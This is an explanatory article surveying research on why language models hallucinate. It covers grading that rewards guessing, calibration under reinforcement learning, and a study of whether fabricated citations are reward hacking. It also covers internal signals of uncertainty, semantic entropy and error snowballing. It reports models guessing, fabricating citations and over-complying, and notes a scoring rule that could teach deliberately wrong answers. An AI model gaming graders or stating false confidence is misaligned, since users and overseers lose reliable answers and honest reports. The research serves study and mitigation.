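Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about facts that pretraining left out. Instead, it often teaches the model to guess, because most tests of language models, and many of the rewards used in training, give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, giving that answer earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

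Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing has a better expected score than abstaining on any question with a finite list of plausible responses. At least one response on the list must be correct, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least one. They can't all be zero, and any response with a probability above zero has a better expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models that search the web. When a search turns up nothing useful, guessing still has a better expected score than admitting failure.

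A leaderboard based on accuracy can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains when it doesn't know. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If the other guesses, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 errors. Two OpenAI models show a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

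Grading can encourage guessing both through training and through developers' choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so training favours guessing. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between data sets, designs and training methods. On a benchmark graded this way, a change that turns wrong guesses into abstentions doesn't raise the score, and it lowers the score if it also removes a few lucky guesses.

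### Ten popular benchmarks

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks scored "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR, IFEval, Omni-MATH, the hardest part of MATH, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They cover school and university subjects, competition mathematics, instruction-following and software repair. In SWE-bench, for example, a model's patch either passes the tests or fails, and replying that it found no fix counts as a failure.

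The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply that admits not knowing could therefore score lower than one that hallucinates. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which adds to the problem.

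The survey is small and covers the main scores on public leaderboards, one of which stopped updating in 2025. Some less prominent tests reward abstention. In one question from a bias benchmark, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy as its main score but also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. The survey cannot show what companies reward in private training, which may differ from what public tests reward.

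### Penalties and confidence targets

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have done. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, an examiner sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

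L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above two-thirds confidence. The version in *Nature* uses the correct value, 3. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

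Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues also propose writing the scoring rule into each question, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. They call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric". If the penalty is not stated, a model suited to a penalty of 1 will abstain too rarely for a penalty of 9, and no imperfect model can be best at both. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust to each case.

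They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, using a simple method for reducing hallucination. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Subtracting each model's score at a penalty of 1 from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers. Without a stated scoring rule, the results were roughly as follows, as percentages of all questions:

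| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and one third in Claude, but it lowered accuracy in all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. It also raised scores slightly at a penalty of zero, but with a changed method in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

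Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions without any encouragement in the prompt. When it was instructed to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Its developer had evidently accepted a lower accuracy score to reduce guessing, so developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards.

Stating a penalty of 1 also improved all four models' scores without the check. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same problem with school-level mathematics questions. The leading models in the study typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, even at a stated penalty of 100. At that penalty, a model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would lose an average of 9.1 points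 per question. Changing a test's instructions is evidently not enough if training has not taught the model to act on them.

### How reinforcement learning affects calibration

Rewarding only correct answers can also distort a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, based on its training text. After pretraining, it produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, this averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while always answering A averages 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

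The best-known example is GPT-4, which became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. But GPT-4 is long out of date, and OpenAI's 2023 charts cover only the probabilities it gave to the answer letters A to D, not what it wrote about its own certainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured stated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then prompted the model to give a numerical confidence with each answer and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. They grouped the answers by confidence and calculated calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

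| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other tasks. It appeared to improve calibration on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, where 63.0% of answers were right, and 0.46 on the other tasks, where 53.9% were right. Both figures match the measured errors. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, and after ordinary training the result was 0.50, no better than chance.

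The base model was hardly better on that measure, at 0.54. It could barely state its confidence usefully even before ordinary reinforcement learning, which did not fix the problem and increased the overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks. Other evidence is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, on which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining, but they also cite two studies in which reasoning models improved their calibration by reflecting on their answers.

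### Rewarding stated confidence and abstention

The reward that includes confidence adds a term known as the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

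p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. It is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

Some scoring rules reward honest probabilities but can also make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns about −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

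In the experiment, the new reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only to 0.34. The new reward's gain carried over only partly to other tasks, where the calibration error was still large at 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

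A model that states its confidence can still give a false answer, so a user or a program has to decide which answers to discard. Other researchers reward the model for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* reports that changing the reward for abstention directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination, across several models and data sets.

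That reward can backfire early in training, when a model that rarely answers correctly gets more reward by abstaining than by trying. It may then stop trying and never learn to answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and describes a two-stage method for avoiding it. In tests on factual questions with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, training with a right-or-wrong reward gave high accuracy but eliminated abstention. Compared with prompting alone, the two-stage method reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% for Llama and 20.3% for Qwen, and raised accuracy by 4.0% and 3.3%.

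All of these experiments trained small models on questions with known answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an even smaller model on logic puzzles and found that each version did best when the test used a penalty close to the one it was trained with. The models therefore learn a particular level of caution, which someone still has to choose.

### The test case of fabricated citations

The experiments so far show that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but not that rewards caused the fabrications in models people use. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence of this in released models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to any grader who does not look it up. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before any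 model answered a question.

The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known sources and a third about real but rarely cited ones. The rest had no correct citation, because Naboulsi had made up their subjects and checked that nothing similar existed. The twelve models had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and came from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training. Each model answered every question under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that permitted uncertainty, and one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. An automatic system checked the citations against databases, and a language model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases.

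Models fabricated citations much more often after post-training. For the real but obscure sources, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Naboulsi later added three models, and across all fifteen the share rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. The low rates for base models are partly misleading, because base models rarely cite anything and a response with no citations counted as free of fabrication. In one family, the base model gave citations in 5.3% of its responses and the final version in 76.3%.

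The clearest result came from changing the prompt and leaving the model alone:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

When asked for citations, post-trained models fabricated more often and base models less often. Naboulsi reports the difference between these two changes as an interaction of 47.8 points. It was 41.5 points with fifteen models. The drop among base models is less certain than the rise among post-trained ones, because the one base model added later fabricated more when asked for citations. Length explains only part of the effect, since post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer.

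The main registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because they are rewarded for it, the rise in fabrication should be steepest for real but obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to have memorised the reference and the incentive to invent one is strongest. With twelve models, the rise was not significantly steeper for obscure sources than for well-known ones, though the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen models, that chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep for obscure sources.

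Instruction-following could explain the rest. Post-trained models are better at doing what a prompt asks, and a model that supplies two citations on request without being able to check them will invent some, even if training never rewarded invention. The timing fits this explanation, because most of the rise was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward for its own. The odds of a fabricated citation were then about 10 times those of the base models, and they were about 17 times those of the base models after each of the later stages.

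Naboulsi found that a simple grader based only on surface features of the citations would favour the models that fabricate more. It scored the post-trained response higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both responses had the same number of citations, so it was mostly rewarding quantity. This makes reward hacking plausible, but settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrication.

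The percentages are rough. The automatic checks had a weighted accuracy of 72% on a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand. The 47.8-point figure also depends on a correction for citations that the databases had wrongly accepted as real. The registered plan did not include this correction, and without it the figure is 33.5 points. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The study did not include leading commercial models, so its results do not apply directly to them.

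When the prompt gave permission to be uncertain, 32% of responses contained a citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

One objection is that users may prefer an answer to an abstention. Somebody trying to remember the title of a film loses little from a wrong guess and may gain a useful lead. On the SimpleQA test, the consistency check removed 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 10 correct ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the other three models, the check is worthwhile even if wrong answers do less harm than that. Instead of abstaining, a model can also label its answer as a guess or give a vaguer one, such as "sometime in autumn" rather than an exact date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring based only on correct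 answers, errors and abstentions does not account for such replies.

No single confidence threshold suits every use. An invented expansion of an acronym is usually harmless, while an invented capacity limit for a lift could injure people. A test can solve this problem by stating the penalty for a wrong answer, but users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A deployed model has to either infer the stakes from the question or report its confidence and let the reader decide whether to rely on the answer. Reporting confidence is more flexible, but it helps only if the confidence is calibrated on the questions people ask, and the results of Damani and colleagues were much weaker outside the training task.

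Incentives do not explain the origin of errors that a model cannot detect, and this is the most important limit of the explanation. The pretraining bound implies that a base model produces falsehoods before anyone grades its answers. A penalty can reduce them afterwards only if the model has some signal of which answers are doubtful. If a model gives a false answer a 95% chance of being right, its expected score is still higher for answering than for abstaining, even with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer.

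The negative scores at high penalties could mean that the four models lacked such a signal or that they had one and did not use it. The consistency check suggests that both happen. It removed many errors using only the models' own answers, so the models had not used an available signal of doubt. But on 9% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model, the first answer was wrong and the model still judged its second answer consistent with the first.

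## How a model represents what it does and does not know

The consistency check on SimpleQA detects a model's uncertainty by comparing its answers. Researchers also look for signs of uncertainty inside the model, in the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Missing facts and missing warnings

Suppose a model gives a false birthday for an obscure poet. The model may not have stored the right date, but that cannot by itself explain the hallucination, because the model could have declined to answer. Either its internal state contained nothing to distinguish this question from those it can answer, or it contained a signal that the question was doubtful and the model answered anyway.

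Researchers can test whether a model lacks a fact by asking the question in many ways, as Kim and colleagues did. To look for a warning signal inside the model, they train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer is wrong. If the probe works on new questions, those numbers contain the information, but the model may not be using it. To find out whether it is, researchers change the signal by hand and see whether the model abstains more or less often.

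A failed probe shows much less than a successful one, since the signal may exist in a form the probe cannot detect. Before testing a probe for fabricated citations, Naboulsi accepted that a result near chance would not be evidence that the models had no signal, because a probe trained on one kind of falsehood can fail on another.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The most detailed account of a warning signal is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper traces how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Features are patterns of internal activity that each tend to appear with something recognisable, such as a person or a topic.

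One test used the name Michael Batkin, and the model had no information about anyone of that name. When the prompt was the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued it with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model's reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

According to the researchers, the model apologises because it declines to answer by default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups. Features related to sport and to Jordan then make "Basketball" the most likely reply. Nothing suppresses the default for Batkin,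 so the model declines.

The researchers tested this account by turning features up or down while the model ran:

| Request | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Turn up "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Turn down "known answer" features | It sometimes replies with words such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Turn up "unknown name" features | It still does not decline |
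| A paper by Josh Batson, a little-known author | Turn up "known answer" features | It hallucinates instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Turn down "known answer" features | It eventually declines instead of hallucinating |

Without intervention, the model credited Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's had, and they suppressed the default. These features respond to a familiar name, whether or not the model has the fact the user wants. The error was therefore a case of a missing warning, and similar errors are likely when users ask about obscure details of famous people.

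The account is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline to name Jordan's sport, but it did not. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the evidence comes from a few prompts on which the method worked well.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar distinction with many more names. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into a small number of active features, to look for features that were active for one group but not the other. The best ones distinguished known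 from unknown entities across all four types. One was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

The smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities when Ferrando and colleagues turned up its unknown-entity feature. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while turning up the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

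The features also affected recall. Some components of the model copy facts from the position of a name to the position of the answer, and these components gave less weight to unknown names. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known names, so the feature can interfere with recalling a fact as well as prompt the model to decline to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same features also affected refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and post-training connected it to declining. The Anthropic study is consistent with this explanation and adds that the model declines by default. The agreement is stronger evidence because the two groups studied different models.

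Another of their experiments gives direct evidence that a model can have some internal warning of an error and answer anyway. They took a small Gemma chat model, set aside the questions it had declined, and looked for features that separated its right answers from its wrong ones before it had begun to answer. The best feature was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a 73% chance of getting a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 50% for guessing. Many wrong answers still came with little or no warning from this feature. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, similarly reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the internal sign that a question has an answer is separate from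 the model's tendency to abstain.

### Measuring doubt from repeated answers

Features are available only to people with access to a model's internals. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on models of that period, needs only the answers. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten for short answers.
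2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. The simplest estimate of p is the group's share of the answers. The standard version uses the probabilities the model gave to them.

Suppose ten answers about a birthday include 3 March five times in various wordings, 12 June three times and 9 October twice. The entropy is

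−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with p = 1 and the entropy is 0.

Grouping answers by meaning is the main improvement over earlier measures. If a model gives one date in ten different wordings, entropy computed over wordings is high even though the answer never changes. But the grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the year and others the full date, and the method counted the difference as uncertainty.

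Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. If all ten answers give the same wrong birthday, the entropy is 0, as it would be if they were all right, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. More samples would only measure the model's distribution more precisely. A model trained on text that repeats a mistake is likely to produce this kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Kim and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include repeated errors. Müller and colleagues point out that every detector based on inconsistency misses repeated errors.

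Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A probe of the model's final internal state scored 0.687, and it did worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one it was tested on. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral that are long out of date, but the result suggests that many of their errors were arbitrary and that resampling could detect them.

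### Hallucination-associated neurons

Running a model ten times for each question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, so they need the extra answers only for training. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies probes, trained on about 25,000 labelled samples, to individual entities in long answers.

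In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal in single neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward layers. They asked six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters trivia questions, and sampled ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 it answered wrongly all ten times. The wrong answers to a question could differ from each other, so they were not necessarily the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

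For every neuron, they divided the size of its output by the size of the whole layer's output, averaged over the tokens that stated the answer. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which predict a false answer, are the hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. H-neurons make up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 among its 348,160 neurons.

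Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on single answers, half of them false, and compared them with classifiers that used the same number of random neurons:

| Test questions | H-neurons, accuracy in six models | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Questions about invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

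The classifiers, trained only on trivia, kept much of their accuracy on biomedical questions. The results for invented things varied more. Four of the six models scored above 85%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, drop a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. The trend had exceptions, and they acknowledge that multiplying activity can push a model into states it never normally reaches. They found that simply suppressing the neurons is not an adequate fix, because the model must also remain helpful.

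The same classifiers worked on the base versions of the models, and post-training had changed these neurons less than most. This evidence supports the conclusion that the internal difference between true and false answers exists before post-training. Gao and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they infer that hallucination originates in pretraining. Naboulsi's comparison of base and post-trained models indicates that post-training can still change how often a model answers when it doesn't know the fact.

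In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues confirmed the detection result but found a much smaller causal effect. Their paper, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, applied a similar method to Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Switching off nine H-neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. One would hope that switching off a cause of hallucination would raise accuracy. The fall is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers marked refusals as wrong, so part of it could come from the model refusing more often. They also did not check whether the change damaged the model's other abilities.

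The particular neurons do not seem to be special either. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 of them was closely correlated with that of neurons the classifier did not select. No neuron appeared in all three selections. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this type of classifier tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample of questions can change which one it keeps. H-neurons are therefore better understood as a sample of the neurons that carry a more widespread signal than as the place where hallucination happens.

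### Transfer to new subjects

A detector is most useful on questions unlike those it learned from. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on each of three question sets and tested it on all three. The AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B were:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

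The score of 0.97 is very high, but the study included only questions that the model always or never answered correctly, which are easier to tell apart than the cases in between. The biomedical probe transferred worst, and it may have learned which biomedical questions are hard for Gemma but little that applies elsewhere.

A probe with a good AUROC on a new subject can still label many answers wrongly. The NQ-Open probe ranked biomedical answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but when it had to label each one true or false, its accuracy averaged over true and false answers was only 54%. The cut-off that worked for web questions was wrong for biomedical ones, so a user would need labelled examples from the new subject to reset it.

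Transfer was much worse across more varied tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained H-neuron classifiers for five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same subject and 0.563 when they came from different subjects.

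Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But several of their tasks ask the model to choose a label, such as whether a financial news item is positive or whether code has a security flaw. A wrong label is an error of judgement, not an invented fact, so we shouldn't expect the same signal to precede both. Gao and colleagues found better transfer because all their tests asked for facts. Together, the studies suggest a warning signal that factual questions partly share, but that is a poor guide to mistakes in general. All these figures come from open-weight models, most of them small, and may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

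### How one error leads to others

The methods so far mostly treat each answer as separate, but in a longer reply, a false statement can affect everything the model writes after it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that an early error can lead to further false claims that the model would reject if asked about them separately.

In one study, GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 answered three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but both models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%.

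The models then gave false justifications for their wrong answers. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, although their product is 9685. Asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. In separate conversations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The models were not missing the facts needed to reject these claims, although a bias towards "no" may explain some of the correct replies, because "no" was the correct answer to the checking questions.

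*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing by learned associations. Mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely to follow, and a false premise in the text can make a false conclusion more likely. Asking the 2023 models to reason step by step before answering reduced their error rates to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. Reasoning models now do this by default. But a mistake in one step could still lead to others. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 reached a wrong answer step by step, it had made a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

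Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models against the web. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose with model size, to 1.71 at 8 billion parameters.

The paper's title makes larger models sound worse than they are. After a true claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim, so the larger model did better in both cases. On one benchmark, the estimated share of false claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest model, and from 11% to about 28% for one with 32 billion parameters. Larger models start with a much lower error rate, but it rises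 more over the course of an answer.

Neighbouring claims may both be false simply because they concern the same difficult topic. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out with an intervention based on a stronger model's probabilities. For each candidate token x, let

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability from the model under study and p_O the probability from the stronger one. If the first model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the stronger one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then δ is −0.59 for one token and 1.61 for the other. Its mean is 0.51 and its variance 1.21. The mean measures how far apart the two models are on average, and the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly they disagree.

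Chakrabarti adjusted the first model's probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the mean fixed. At the best setting, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. Making the adjustment only between one false claim and the next prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. These results are better evidence of a causal chain than the ratios are. But the adjustment relies on the stronger model at every step, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

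Warning signals also weaken once an error is in the text. The model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first false claim and then halved within one token, whereas its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was about 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 that began a run, so semantic entropy gave a weaker warning for most of the errors.

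Chakrabarti concludes that the model cannot detect this risk. That is true by definition for a detector that uses only the model's output probabilities, because δ also depends on the stronger model. A probe of the model's internal state might still pick up a related signal. Checking each claim in a new conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes the influence of the earlier text but cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time it is asked.

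## How missing, false and low-quality training text lowers accuracy

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have learned it from its training text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), lists missing, false, outdated and conflicting training text among the causes of hallucination. Text with little useful content can also cause errors indirectly, by taking up training that could have gone to facts.

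| Quality | How a lack of it lowers accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training gives the model little reason to prefer the right answer | A minor poet's birthplace appears in one document |
| Truth | Training raises the probability of a false statement | Many web pages repeat that people use only 10% of their brains |
| Currency | Text that was once right outnumbers newer text, or the newer text does not exist yet | Most pages about a disease recommend a treatment that doctors have abandoned |
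| Consistency | The model gives some probability to each competing version | Histories disagree about the date of a battle |
| Density | The model meets each fact less often and stores useless material instead | A few facts lie among millions of random product codes |

### How often the text mentions a fact

People write very little about most subjects compared with a few popular ones. Even on Wikipedia, 99.7% of entities fall outside a small, heavily linked group, according to *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from text.

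The classic study of how scarce training text affects accuracy is Kandpal, Deng and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

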